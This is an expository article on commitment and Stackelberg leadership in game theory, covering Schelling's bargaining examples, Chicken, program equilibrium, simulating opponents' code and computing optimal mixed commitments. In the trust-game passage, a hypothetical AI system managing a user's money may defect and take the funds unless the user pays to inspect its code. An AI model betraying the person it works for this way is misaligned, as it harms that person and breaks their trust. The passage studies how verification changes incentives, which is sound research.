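# Committing first against an agent whose responses can be predicted

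## Games, best responses and the power to bind oneself

In game theory, which studies decisions whose results depend on what others decide, a commitment is a choice of strategy that its maker cannot revise after the other side has responded. If an agent can predict how another will respond to each commitment it might make, it can choose the one whose predicted response suits it best. The agent that commits is the leader, or Stackelberg leader, and the agent that sees the commitment and responds to it is the follower. A firm that builds a large factory before its rival has decided how large a factory to build is a leader, and so is a buyer who can prove that he has no authority to raise his offer.

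The leader gives up the freedom to change her mind, and she benefits from how the other side responds once it knows she has done so.

### A game with two rows and two columns

A game has players, who may be people, firms, states or computer programs. Each player chooses from a set of actions, and each combination of actions gives every player a payoff, a number that measures how good the outcome is for that player. A strategy is a complete plan for playing. If both players act once and neither sees what the other has done, a strategy can be a single action. If one player sees the other's action before acting, that player's strategy must include a response to each action the other could take.

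*On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) uses the following game to show the advantage of commitment. One player, Row, picks row U or D, and the other, Column, picks column L or R. The first number in each cell is Row's payoff and the second is Column's.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **D** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

A best response is the action that gives a player the highest payoff, given the other player's strategy. If Row plays U, Column's best response is L, which gives him 1 rather than 0. If Row plays D, his best response is R, which also gives him 1 rather than 0. Row's best response is U whatever Column does, because it gives her one unit more than D (1 rather than 0 against L, and 3 rather than 2 against R).

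Now suppose they choose at the same time. Column can work out that Row will play U, so he plays L, and each gets 1. The pair (U, L) is this game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies, one for each player, in which every player's strategy is a best response to the others'. *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (Myerson, 2009) gives the usual reason for taking such equilibria seriously. If everybody believed a prediction that was not an equilibrium, at least one player would do better by departing from it, so the players could not all go on believing it.

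The bottom-right cell looks better than this one, since Row gets 2 there instead of 1 and Column still gets 1. But they won't reach it if they move simultaneously, because Column has no reason to expect Row to play D.

If Row can bind herself to D before Column moves, and can show him that she has done so, Column must choose between payoffs of 0 and 1, so he plays R. The outcome is (2, 1), which doubles Row's payoff.

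It is worth being exact about where the extra unit comes from, since the rest of the subject grows out of it. Write u₁(s₁, s₂) for Row's payoff when she plays s₁ and Column plays s₂, and BR₂(s₁) for Column's best response to s₁. In simultaneous play Row looks for the s₁ that makes u₁(s₁, s₂) as large as possible for whatever s₂ she expects, and nothing she does can shift s₂. As a leader she looks for the s₁ that makes u₁(s₁, BR₂(s₁)) as large as possible, and here Column's action moves along with hers. In the table, the first problem is a comparison within a column, 1 against 0 or 3 against 2, and U wins both times. The second is a comparison between the top left cell and the bottom right one, 1 against 2, and D wins. Row's payoffs are the same in both problems. (She could do better still by committing to a suitable probability of playing D, but that takes more machinery.)

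Column's rule of playing L against U and R against D is a response function, which specifies what an agent will do for each action the other side might take or commit to. To find her best commitment, Row needs to know this function and her own payoffs, but not why Column follows it. Column's responses in this game are all best responses, but an agent could follow a different rule, including one that lowers its own payoff in some cases.

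### Why saying so is not enough

Conitzer points out that Row gains nothing by announcing that she will play D without binding herself to it. Breaking her word would get her 3 instead of 2 if Column believed her and played R, and 1 instead of 0 if he did not believe her and played L. Column can see that she gains one unit by breaking her word in either case, so he plays L, as he would have without the announcement.

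Row needs a way to remove that reason. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1960) describes a commitment as an act by which a player visibly and irreversibly reduces some of her own payoffs. In the game above, suppose Row signs an enforceable contract to forfeit 2 units to a third party if she plays U. Her payoffs in the top row fall from 1 and 3 to −1 and 1, while those in the bottom row stay at 0 and 2. D is now better for her whatever Column does. Column reads the contract and plays R, and Row collects 2 without forfeiting anything. Any penalty larger than 1 would have the same effect.

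So Row comes out ahead even though she has made two of her four possible outcomes worse and none of them better. Schelling thought that hardly any other principle captured so strikingly what is peculiar to games that mix conflict with common interest. When a decision involves nobody else, a person who chooses sensibly never gains from having some of the options made worse. Row gains because the other player sees what she has done and acts on what he expects her to do.

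### Chicken and the ultimatum game

Two other games will come up repeatedly. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other on a narrow road, and each can swerve or go straight. Each would like to be the one who goes straight while the other gets out of the way, and a crash is the worst result for both. With the payoffs used throughout what follows, the game looks like this:

| | Swerve | Straight |
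|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Straight** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

A driver's best response is to swerve if the other goes straight, getting 1 instead of 0, and to go straight if the other swerves, getting 4 instead of 3. The game therefore has two equilibria without randomising, in each of which one driver swerves and the other goes straight. In a third equilibrium, each driver goes straight with probability one half, so they crash a quarter of the time and each has an expected payoff of 2. If both swerve, each gets 3, but this is not an equilibrium because either driver would do better by going straight.

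The payoffs don't determine which driver should yield, and Myerson notes that the argument for expecting an equilibrium gives no way to choose among several. One driver can settle the matter by committing. If he speeds up until he can no longer stop, and the other realises it, the other has to yield. This example comes from Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), which became the second chapter of his book. He compares it to the legal doctrine of the "last clear chance", under which the two parties to an accident may lose the power to prevent it at different times. The driver who commits gives up his own chance to prevent the crash and leaves the last one to the other, who gets 1 by yielding and 0 by not yielding.

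In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to split 10 units, in whole numbers, and a responder accepts or refuses. If the responder accepts, they divide the units as proposed. If he refuses, both get nothing. The rules allow no haggling or second offer. A responder who cares only about his own share will accept 1 unit, since 1 is more than nothing. A proposer who knows this offers 1 and keeps 9.

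In this game the rules supply the commitment. Schelling reached the same structure by imagining a culture in which everybody treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. If each side there knows the worst price the other would accept, bargaining comes down to making the first firm offer, because the other side can then only take it or leave it, and will take it.

The proposer's advantage depends on the responder being unable to bind himself. Suppose he could commit, before hearing any proposal, to refuse everything below 9, and could prove it. The proposer would then choose between keeping 1 and keeping nothing, so she would offer him 9. This is a conditional commitment, one that makes a player's action depend on what the other side does. It is also a threat in Schelling's sense, because the responder has committed himself to a refusal he would much prefer not to carry out if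 a low offer came. The proposer still speaks first, but the responder has become the leader. Who leads depends on the order in which the players bind themselves, which may differ from the order in which they move.

### From duopoly to bargaining

The formal model is older than most of game theory. The German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg published it in 1934 in a book on market forms, translated into English as *Market Structure and Equilibrium* (2011). In his model, one firm moves first and others follow. In the standard two-firm version, the leader sets its output, anticipating how the follower will respond, and the follower sees that quantity and chooses its own. In a comment printed with the translation, the economist Eric Maskin remarks that the model anticipated subgame perfect equilibrium by many years. This later, more general idea requires a plan to remain sensible at every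 point that play could reach, so one solves a game by starting from the last move and working backwards. The reasoning about Row and Column above uses the same method, finding Column's answer to each row before Row's choice between rows.

Von Stackelberg's leader moves first by assumption. Schelling asked how a player comes to have such an advantage, and answered that she can often create it by destroying some of her own options. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, a short note of 1993, he recalled that the idea came to him in graduate school from reading reviews of the founding treatise on game theory, not the treatise itself. He then spent five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations, where he kept seeing examples of it. He wrote in his 1956 essay that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". Myerson writes that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten,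 who helped build the modern theory of equilibrium, credited Schelling with being the first to point out how much depends on whether a player can make firm commitments.

Schelling's main illustration is the sale of a house. The house is worth $20,000 to the buyer, and the seller would accept less than $16,000. The buyer wants to pay no more than $16,000, but claiming that this is his limit won't help if the seller knows he would pay more. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he does. Now even a price one dollar higher would cost him $21,001 in all, so he would rather give up the house. The bet has made his claimed limit real, and the seller can only accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

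### What a leader needs

The house sale also shows how the tactic can fail. A player becomes a leader only if his commitment is binding, the follower sees it, and the follower has not already bound himself.

Schelling pointed out that the seller could get the buyer released from the bet. The seller could offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer, adding that otherwise he will sell at $16,000. If the third party refused, he would collect nothing from the bet, so he has every reason to agree. If the buyer had bet with a large number of people, buying them all out might be too much trouble, and the commitment would be firmer. The same problem arises in general, because a leader usually wants to escape the commitment once the follower has responded. After Column has chosen R, Row would get 3 by switching to U, so her commitment has to hold even though she would gain by breaking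 it.

A commitment that the other player doesn't know about can be worse than none. If Row has bound herself to D without Column knowing, he expects U and plays L, and both get 0. Without the commitment, Row would have got 1. A secret bet would not help the house buyer either, because the seller would keep holding out for a price the buyer can no longer afford.

The last condition fails if the other side has already bound itself. If the seller in Schelling's story has already made a binding demand for $19,000, the buyer's bet produces no sale. If a driver in Chicken removes his steering wheel after his opponent has removed hers, they crash. Two sides that both understand the advantage of binding themselves first have a reason to hurry, which is dangerous because both may end up bound to incompatible positions.

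### The question for the predictable agent

In a game of pure conflict, such as rock-paper-scissors, a player loses if his opponent can foresee his next move. In games like the ones above, where the players' interests partly overlap, Schelling saw the advantage in adopting behavior that the other side will take for granted. The driver who cannot stop, for example, wins because he is perfectly predictable.

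The driver who swerves is predictable too, and the first driver relied on that. The first driver will go straight whatever the other does, while the other's action depends on what he sees. The driver who swerves is also the reasonable one, at least in the sense that he does the best he can in the situation he faces. He gets 1, whereas two drivers who both swerved would have had 3 each. Column, by contrast, gets 1 whether or not Row commits, so her commitment leaves him no worse off. The responder who accepts any positive offer gets 1 unit out of 10. A responder whom everyone knows to refuse small offers is just as predictable, but a proposer who can predict his response will offer him more.

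These cases support different conclusions and leave open whether being reasonable and predictable puts an agent at a disadvantage.

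## How reading a decision procedure decides who leads and who follows

Suppose agent A can read agent B's decision procedure, meaning whatever determines what B will do, such as a set of standing orders or a program's source code. A could still be the follower, because a follower also sees what the other side has settled on and responds to it. Knowing what B will do therefore doesn't guarantee that A comes out ahead.

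When A reads B's decision procedure, whether A leads or follows depends on what A finds. If B will take the same action whatever A does, A can only choose its best response to that action, and B leads. If B's action depends on A's, and A can still commit before B acts, then A can choose which of B's responses it will get. If those responses are best responses, A is the leader.

### Both cases in Chicken

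Here are three procedures for a driver in Chicken. The word in brackets after each name is the input that the procedure receives.

```
AlwaysStraight(other):
    return STRAIGHT

SwerveIfStraight(action):
    if action is STRAIGHT: return SWERVE
    otherwise: return STRAIGHT

SimulateAndRespond(other):
    action = run other, with SimulateAndRespond as its opponent
    return the best response to action
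```

AlwaysStraight ignores its input. SwerveIfStraight requires as input the move the other driver makes or is bound to make. SimulateAndRespond receives the other driver's whole procedure and runs a copy of it to find out that driver's move. In Chicken, the last line of SimulateAndRespond applies the same rule as SwerveIfStraight.

Suppose B uses AlwaysStraight and A uses SimulateAndRespond. A runs a copy of B's procedure, which returns STRAIGHT. A would then get 1 for swerving and 0 for going straight, so it swerves. A gets 1 and B gets 4, although A predicted B perfectly and B knew nothing about A.

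Now suppose B uses SwerveIfStraight, and A reads that rule while still free to bind itself. If A binds itself to swerving, B will go straight and A will get 1. If A binds itself to going straight, B will swerve and A will get 4. So A binds itself to going straight, B sees this and swerves, and the payoffs are reversed.

A does the same calculation in both cases. If f(x) is B's response when A is bound to x, then A, like Row when she leads, looks for the x that maximises u_A(x, f(x)). Under AlwaysStraight, f(x) is STRAIGHT for either x, so A chooses between payoffs of 1 and 0. Under SwerveIfStraight, f(x) changes with x, and A chooses between payoffs of 1 and 4. A fixed action is a constant response function. How much A gains from reading B depends on whether f varies and whether it varies in A's favour.

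A must also be able to commit before B acts. If A knows B's rule but cannot do this, the rule has no commitment to respond to, and the two drivers are back in the simultaneous game with its three equilibria.

### Programs as strategies

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) formally models this kind of situation. It starts from John von Neumann's observation that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. In a program game, each player submits a program instead of choosing an action directly. A computer runs each program with the other player's program as input, and each program returns an action. The actions take effect at the same time, as in an ordinary simultaneous game.

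Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, give a recent statement of the model for two players. Write run(p, q) for the action that program p returns when its input is program q. The outcome map takes a pair of programs to a pair of actions:

outcome(p₁, p₂) = (run(p₁, p₂), run(p₂, p₁))

Each player's payoff from a pair of programs is the payoff that the original game assigns to the two actions the programs return. The program game is therefore an ordinary game whose strategies are programs, and a program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of that game. For every action there is a constant program, such as AlwaysStraight, that ignores its input and returns that action. Submitting a constant program is like choosing an action in the original game, except that the other player's program can take that choice into account.

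With the two constant programs and SimulateAndRespond available to both players, Chicken becomes this:

| | AlwaysSwerve | AlwaysStraight | SimulateAndRespond |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AlwaysSwerve** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 | 1, 4 |
| **AlwaysStraight** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **SimulateAndRespond** | 4, 1 | 1, 4 | never finishes |

When AlwaysStraight meets SimulateAndRespond, AlwaysStraight gets 4 and SimulateAndRespond gets 1. This pair is a program equilibrium because neither player could gain by submitting a different program. The owner of AlwaysStraight already has the highest payoff in the game, and the owner of SimulateAndRespond faces a car that will go straight whatever she submits, so she can get at most 1.

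A more elaborate program would do no better than a constant one here, as long as it doesn't randomise. Suppose player 2 submits SimulateAndRespond, and player 1 submits a program p₁ that finishes and returns action x against it. SimulateAndRespond finds x by running p₁ on the same input, then returns BR₂(x), player 2's best response to x. Player 1 therefore gets u₁(x, BR₂(x)), the same payoff as from the constant program "always x".

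The table shows that, against either constant program, SimulateAndRespond does at least as well as anything else its owner could submit, so it isn't necessarily a bad program. It never crashes into AlwaysStraight, while two copies of AlwaysStraight crash and get nothing. Its weakness is that an opponent who expects to meet it has a reason to submit AlwaysStraight.

The model assumes that a program can work out from another program's text what that program will do, which may be hard. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, distinguish a program's text from the function it computes, and note that a neural network's millions of parameters are very hard to read as text. They instead write agents' policies as ordinary source code, and have a language model revise one agent's code to best-respond to the other's fixed code. If the fixed code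 ignores its opponent, the agent being revised is in the same position as SimulateAndRespond facing a constant program.

### What "first" means

In the program game, AlwaysStraight leads and SimulateAndRespond follows because SimulateAndRespond's action depends on AlwaysStraight's, but not vice versa. The computer can run the programs in either order without changing the payoffs, and their actions take effect together.

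In *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), an essay on agents who rush to make commitments, Kokotajlo warns that "first" and "later" in such arguments depend on which of the other side's commitments an agent has learned about when it makes its own choice, not on clock time.

Committing first gives a programmer the lead only if the commitment fixes something that the other side then has to adapt to. Suppose one programmer writes SimulateAndRespond on Monday and cannot change it afterwards. On Tuesday her opponent reads it and submits AlwaysStraight. She committed first but still follows, because the rule she fixed on Monday let her opponent's choice determine her action. If she had submitted AlwaysStraight on Monday, her opponent could have done no better than to submit a program that swerves.

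Prediction can even let the player who acts later lead. In Derek Parfit's hitchhiker problem, a driver finds a man stranded in the desert and will take him to town only if she predicts that he will pay her once they arrive. His predicted choice therefore determines hers, even though she acts first. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, point out that the predictor's behaviour is usually taken as given in problems of this kind, and the only question is how the person being predicted should choose. In a game, the predictor is also a player and may decide not to predict.

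### Two programs that simulate each other

The bottom right cell of the table has no payoffs because when both players submit SimulateAndRespond, neither program ever returns an action. Each program has to run the other before it can return anything, and the copy it runs must in turn run a copy of the first program, and so on without end. Each action depends on the other, so neither comes first.

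One can define the game to avoid the problem of programs that never finish. Tennenholtz uses a programming language without loops, so every program finishes. Duclaux and colleagues admit only sets of programs that all finish when run against one another, and have their programs search for proofs about the opponent instead of simulating it. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) leaves the payoffs undefined if the programs fail to halt.

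Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, found a way for programs to simulate each other and still reach an answer. His program plays the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. It cooperates with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent's program playing against it and copies the opponent's simulated move. If two such programs meet, each simulation has a chance ε of being the last, so the chain ends with probability one. If ε is 1 per cent, the chain contains 99 simulations on average.

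SimulateAndRespond can use the same device. The program swerves without simulating the other driver 1 per cent of the time, and otherwise simulates and best-responds as before. When two of these programs meet in Chicken, some copy in the chain of simulations eventually swerves without simulating. The copy that was simulating it goes straight in response, the next one up swerves, and the responses keep alternating up to the real driver, who goes straight if the number of simulations was odd. This happens with probability 99/199, or just under half the time. The two chains are independent because each program draws its own random numbers, so the drivers crash in just under a quarter of their encounters and average about 2 each.

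That is almost exactly the randomised equilibrium of the simultaneous game. Each driver has responded perfectly to a simulated opponent, but the real opponent's random draws came out differently, so neither has learned what the other will actually do. Against AlwaysStraight, the repaired program always swerves, either by default or in response, so AlwaysStraight still gets 4 and keeps its advantage even though the regress has ended.

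The repair fails with three players because each program that has to simulate both of its opponents starts 2 − 2ε new simulations on average, so for small ε the simulations multiply faster than they end. Cooper and colleagues avoid this by giving all the programs the same random sequence and removing part of it at each level, which guarantees that a simulated program stops sooner than the one simulating it. In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) instead have both agents watch a single simulation of their encounter, inside which the simulated agents watch another. The nesting ends because each simulation has a small chance, say 1 per cent, of being refused. They prove that this is strategically equivalent to playing the original game repeatedly.

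### Paying to look

No circle can form if only one player can simulate the other. Kovařík and colleagues studied this case in a 2023 paper. They take any two-player game and give one player, the simulator, an extra action. She pays a cost c, which may be zero, learns exactly what the other player will do, including the result of any randomising, and plays a best response. If the other player has chosen b, she gets the highest payoff available against b, minus c. The other player doesn't know whether she has simulated him.

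The main example is a trust game. Alice has $100,000 and could let an AI system from a company called Bobble manage it. If she trusts Bobble and it cooperates, each gains $25,000. If it defects, she loses her $100,000 and Bobble gains $150,000. If she declines, neither gains anything. Without simulation, in every equilibrium Bobble defects with high probability and Alice declines.

Bobble then shares some of its code, and Alice can hire a programmer for $7,000 to find out whether the system will cooperate. Alice always checking and Bobble always cooperating can't be an equilibrium, because she would then save the fee by trusting blindly, and Bobble would defect. Instead, both randomise. Bobble gets $25,000 from cooperating and $150,000 from defecting if Alice hasn't checked, so it is indifferent when she trusts blindly with probability 25/150, or one sixth. Checking saves Alice $100,000 whenever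 Bobble defects, so her expected saving equals the $7,000 fee when Bobble defects 7 per cent of the time. At these probabilities Alice gains $16,250 on average and Bobble $25,000. The equilibrium in which she walks out also remains.

If the programmer's fee falls, Alice still checks five times in six, because that rate keeps Bobble indifferent, but Bobble defects less. Kovařík and colleagues show that this pattern is general, except at a finite number of fees where the equilibrium jumps. They also study games in which both players would do strictly better than in every equilibrium if the simulated player could commit to an action. In these games, leaving aside certain ties, allowing simulation at a low enough fee creates an equilibrium that is strictly better for both.

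The reason is that being simulated can have the same effect as making a commitment. If somebody pays the simulator to simulate the other player, so that c is negative, she always does so and best-responds, which makes the other player the leader. This can hurt the simulator, as in the following game, where she picks the row and her payoff comes first.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
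| **D** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

In simultaneous play, the column player does better with L in either row, so he plays L, she responds with D, and she gets 2. If he knows that she will look, he expects 1 from L, because she would respond with D, and 2 from R, because she would respond with U. He therefore plays R, and her payoff falls to 1, before counting any subsidy for simulation. When simulation is free, the original equilibrium survives alongside this one, but when it is subsidised, the original disappears. Being free not to look doesn't protect her. Looking does her no harm if his action is fixed, but he changes his action because he expects her to look. She would therefore do better if she could prove that she won't look.

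Subsidised simulation has a similar effect in Chicken. It removes the randomised equilibrium and the one that favours the simulator, leaving only the outcome in which the simulated driver goes straight. With the payoffs used here, the simulator gets 1, compared with 4, 2 or 1 in the three equilibria of the simultaneous game. In zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, simulation can never help the simulated player or hurt the simulator.

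Simulation can also leave both players worse off. In another example from the same paper, two people can start a business that earns each 100. The second partner then puts his share in an account protected by a four-letter password, which the first could try to guess. There are 456,976 possibilities and a wrong guess would send her to jail, so she doesn't try. But if she can simulate his choice of password with little effort, she will rob him. He foresees this and refuses to go into business, so neither gets the 100. In other games, both players do best when simulation takes an amount of effort that leads the simulator to do it only some of the time.

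Much of this depends on the simulator learning the exact action. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, assume instead that she learns only the probabilities. A random password is then safe, but simulation no longer helps in the basic trust game. In their version, Alice, the simulator, gains 20 if she trusts Bob and he cooperates, and loses 100 if he defects. Once she has paid to simulate, she can't get the money back, so she will trust any program that cooperates at least 100/120 of the time, or about 83 per cent. Bob therefore has no reason to submit one that cooperates more often. But at 83 per cent Alice only breaks even on trusting him and doesn't recover the cost of simulating. She therefore doesn't simulate, and the only equilibrium is again the one in which she walks out.

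The arrangement can work if Alice can also trust Bob partially, gaining 10 if he cooperates and losing 25 if he defects. She then prefers full trust only if his program cooperates at least 75/85 of the time, about 88 per cent. Below that, Bob loses the larger profits that full trust brings him. At 88 per cent, Alice expects to gain nearly 6, enough to cover a small fee. In one equilibrium, Bob usually submits such a program but occasionally submits one that always defects, and both players profit.

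The same paper also considers the case where Bob's program sees Alice's move before it acts, and Alice can give up some payoff to read his response function, the whole rule for how he responds to her. She is then in a position like that of the driver who reads SwerveIfStraight, except that Bob chooses the rule knowing that she may read it. He can make it respond harshly to every move except the one he wants from her, and make that move only just worth choosing. Kovařík and colleagues prove that, if the rule may not pick a response when another would be better for both players, simulation adds no equilibrium that is better for both. In any equilibrium where she might read the rule, she would get only her maxmin value, the most she can guarantee herself whatever Bob does, so she would have no reason to give up payoff to read it.

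An opponent gains from reading SwerveIfStraight because it responds as well as it can to each action separately, without considering which action this encourages. A proposer in the ultimatum game gains far less from reading the rule of a responder who refuses anything below 9.

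## How the best commitment is computed

If Row can commit only to a single action in the game from Conitzer, shown again here, her best choice is D, which gives her a payoff of 2.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **D** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Row can get more than 2 with a mixed commitment, in which she binds herself to a probability of playing each action. Column sees the probabilities but not the action she draws. Suppose she plays U with probability p and D otherwise. Column then expects p from L and 1 − p from R, so R is a best response when p is at most one half. If he plays R, Row gets 3 when she draws U and 2 when she draws D, or 2 + p on average. She therefore wants the highest p at which Column still plays R. At 0.49 she gets 2.49, at 0.499 she gets 2.499, and at one half she gets 2.5, provided Column still plays R when he is indifferent.

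Row prefers U to D when Column plays R. She plays D only to keep him playing R, and playing D half the time is enough.

### Showing the odds but not the draw

A mixed commitment differs from drawing an action at random and then publicly committing to it. If Row tossed a coin and showed Column the result, he would play L whenever it came up U and R whenever it came up D. She would get 1 half the time and 2 the other half, an average of 1.5. Changing the odds couldn't raise her average above 2. The extra half unit from the mixed commitment depends on Column having to choose one response without seeing which action she drew.

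The follower therefore needs to know only the odds. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2024), in *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers*, describe a common case in which followers can observe how often the leader takes each action over a long period, but not what she is doing this time. Someone planning an attack on an airport might watch it for weeks and learn how often guards man each checkpoint, without learning where they will be on a given morning. Security services have used systems that calculate such mixtures to schedule checks at Los Angeles airport, air marshals on flights and US Coast Guard patrols. A program whose code an opponent can read is in a similar position if it draws its random numbers only when it runs.

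### One linear program for each response

With two actions, Row has only one probability to choose, but the number of possible mixtures grows quickly with more actions. A leader with ten actions who considered only whole percentages would have about 4.3 trillion mixtures to check, and might still miss the best one.

Conitzer and the computer scientist Tuomas Sandholm published a much faster method in 2006. Rather than go through the leader's commitments and find the follower's response to each, they go through the follower's actions. For each one, they find the leader's best mixture among those that make this action a best response. Call the follower's action t, and write p(s₁) for the probability that the leader puts on her action s₁. The problem for t is then as follows, with every sum running over the leader's actions:

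```
choose     p(s₁) for every leader action s₁
maximise   Σ p(s₁) · u₁(s₁, t)
subject to Σ p(s₁) · u₂(s₁, t) ≥ Σ p(s₁) · u₂(s₁, s₂)
               for every follower action s₂
           Σ p(s₁) = 1
           p(s₁) ≥ 0 for every leader action s₁
```

The second line is the leader's expected payoff if the follower plays t. The first constraint ensures that he has no reason to play anything else, and the remaining two make the p(s₁) a set of probabilities. This is a linear program, meaning the unknowns appear only in weighted sums. Fast methods for solving linear programs have existed for decades. The leader solves one for each follower action and keeps the solution that gives her the highest payoff. If no mixture makes t a best response, the program for t has no solution and she discards it.

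In the U/D game there are two programs, one for L and one for R:

| Follower's action | Row maximises | Subject to | Best p | Row's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **L** | p | p ≥ 1 − p | 1 | 1 |
| **R** | 3p + 2(1 − p) | 1 − p ≥ p | 1/2 | 2.5 |

Row chooses the second. Her Stackelberg value in this game is 2.5, the most she can get by committing if Column best-responds and breaks ties in her favour.

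The same method shows that randomising doesn't help the leader in Chicken. Let q be the probability that she goes straight. Swerving is a best response for the follower if q is at least one half, and the leader then gets 3 + q, which is highest at q = 1. Going straight is a best response if q is at most one half, and she then gets 1 − q, which is highest at q = 0. The two programs give her 4 and 1, so she commits to going straight with certainty.

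Splitting the problem by response makes it tractable because each program then covers a range of probabilities in which the leader's payoff has no jumps. As long as the follower's response stays the same, her payoff changes linearly with her probabilities, but it can jump when his response changes. In the U/D game, her payoff rises from 2 to 2.5 as p increases from 0 to one half, drops to just over 0.5 as soon as p passes one half, and then rises to 1.

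### Why the best mixture leaves the follower indifferent

Row's best commitment is exactly at the edge of the drop, for a reason that applies beyond this example. Suppose a leader randomises and the follower strictly prefers his response to every alternative. She can then shift a little probability in either direction between two of the actions she mixes without changing his response. Her payoff changes linearly with the shift, so one direction raises it unless the two actions are worth the same to her. She can keep shifting that way until one action has no probability left or another response becomes equally good for the follower. So if her best commitment is unique and involves randomising, he must be indifferent between at least two responses.

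At p = 1/2, Column expects 0.5 from either action, but Row gets 2.5 if Column plays R and only 0.5 if he plays L. Most work on the subject assumes that an indifferent follower picks the response the leader prefers, and calls the result a strong Stackelberg equilibrium. *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual defence, which is that the leader can often induce this choice by changing her probabilities slightly. For example, Row can put 49.9 per cent on U instead of 50, and Column then does better by playing R.

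If Column settled ties against her, Row would have no best commitment. She could get 2.499 or 2.4999, but the commitment that would give her 2.5 creates a tie, which Column would settle against her. Coniglio (2018), in *Computing a Pessimistic Leader-Follower Equilibrium with Multiple Followers*, deals with this by looking for the value that the leader can approach and a commitment that comes within a chosen distance of it. With a single follower, this pessimistic version is also quick to solve. Bernhard von Stengel and Shmuel Zamir proved that in almost all games the leader can get as close as she likes to the Stackelberg value, even if the follower settles every tie against her. In the exceptions, no small change to the commitment helps, for instance if Column gets the same payoff from L and R whatever Row does.

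That result concerns the payoff the leader can approach, while Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, study the commitment meant to achieve it. They call an optimal commitment unstable if the follower has another best response to it that leaves the leader strictly worse off. They prove that, for any fixed follower payoffs, if the leader's payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, then with probability one her best commitment is unique and is either a single action or an unstable mixture. If the follower's payoffs are random too, a best commitment to a single action is stable with probability one.

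Their simplest example happens to give the follower the same payoffs that Column has in the U/D game. Let the leader's payoffs be a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row. The only mixture that can be her unique best commitment is half and half, which gives her (a + c)/2 if the follower plays L and (b + d)/2 if he plays R. The mixture is stable only if these two values are equal. For Row they are 0.5 and 2.5, and for payoffs drawn at random from a continuous range, the probability that they are equal is zero.

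The difference is also unlikely to be trivial. If the leader's payoffs are spread evenly between −W and W, the probability that her best commitment is a mixture and the difference is Δ or less is at most a constant times Δ/W. The constant depends on the number of actions.

The result may not hold in games whose payoffs have a special structure. In rock-paper-scissors, a leader who plays each action a third of the time makes the follower indifferent between responses, but the leader's average payoff is also the same whichever response the follower chooses. The same holds in every zero-sum game, since two responses that give the follower equal payoffs also give the leader equal payoffs.

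In other games, the theorem is a reason not to commit too close to the point where the follower is indifferent between responses. If Row plays U with probability 0.49, Column loses only 0.02 by playing L, while she loses 2. He might play L if he is slightly careless or willing to lose a little to hurt her. If she plays U with probability 0.4, she gives up 0.1 of her 2.5, but he would lose 0.2 by playing L. Bulinski and colleagues recommend planning for a follower who might choose any response within some margin of his best, although they note that existing methods for doing this don't scale well.

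A careful follower can cause the same trouble if he has to infer the odds from observation. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) examines a follower who has watched a limited number of the leader's draws. Suppose Column has seen 101 draws and takes the proportions he saw as Row's true odds. If she plays U exactly half the time, he is as likely as not to have seen more U than D, in which case he plays L. Her average is 1.5, less than she would get by always playing D. Watching 1,001 draws would make no difference, because an odd number of fair coin tosses is always equally likely to favour either side. With p at 0.4, he would wrongly play L after 101 draws only about 2 per cent of the time, and she would average about 2.36.

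### Making the action depend on the follower's

So far the leader has fixed her odds without regard to what the follower does. In some games, such as the prisoner's dilemma, this kind of commitment doesn't help her. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Whatever odds the leader commits to, the follower does better by defecting, so the program for cooperation has no solution. The leader's best commitment is to defect, and both get 1.

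Suppose the leader can see or predict the follower's action before she acts, and so can make a conditional commitment. She could promise to cooperate if he cooperates and defect if he defects. He would then get 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so he would cooperate, and both would get 3. *Leadership scenarios in prisoner's dilemma game* (2019) traces this solution to Nigel Howard, who studied such rules as "metagames".

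But she can keep more for herself. Suppose she promises to cooperate with probability r if the follower cooperates, and to defect if he defects. Cooperating gives him 3r on average and defecting gives him 1, so he has no reason to defect as long as r is at least one third. When he cooperates, she gets 3r + 5(1 − r), or 5 − 2r, on average. This rises as r falls, so she sets r at one third and gets 13/3, or about 4.33. The follower cooperates every time and averages 1, the same as if both had defected.

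The follower is again exactly indifferent, and the leader again loses a lot if he defects, with her payoff falling from 4.33 to 1. If she cooperated 40 per cent of the time instead of 33, he would get 1.2 for cooperating and she would still get 4.2.

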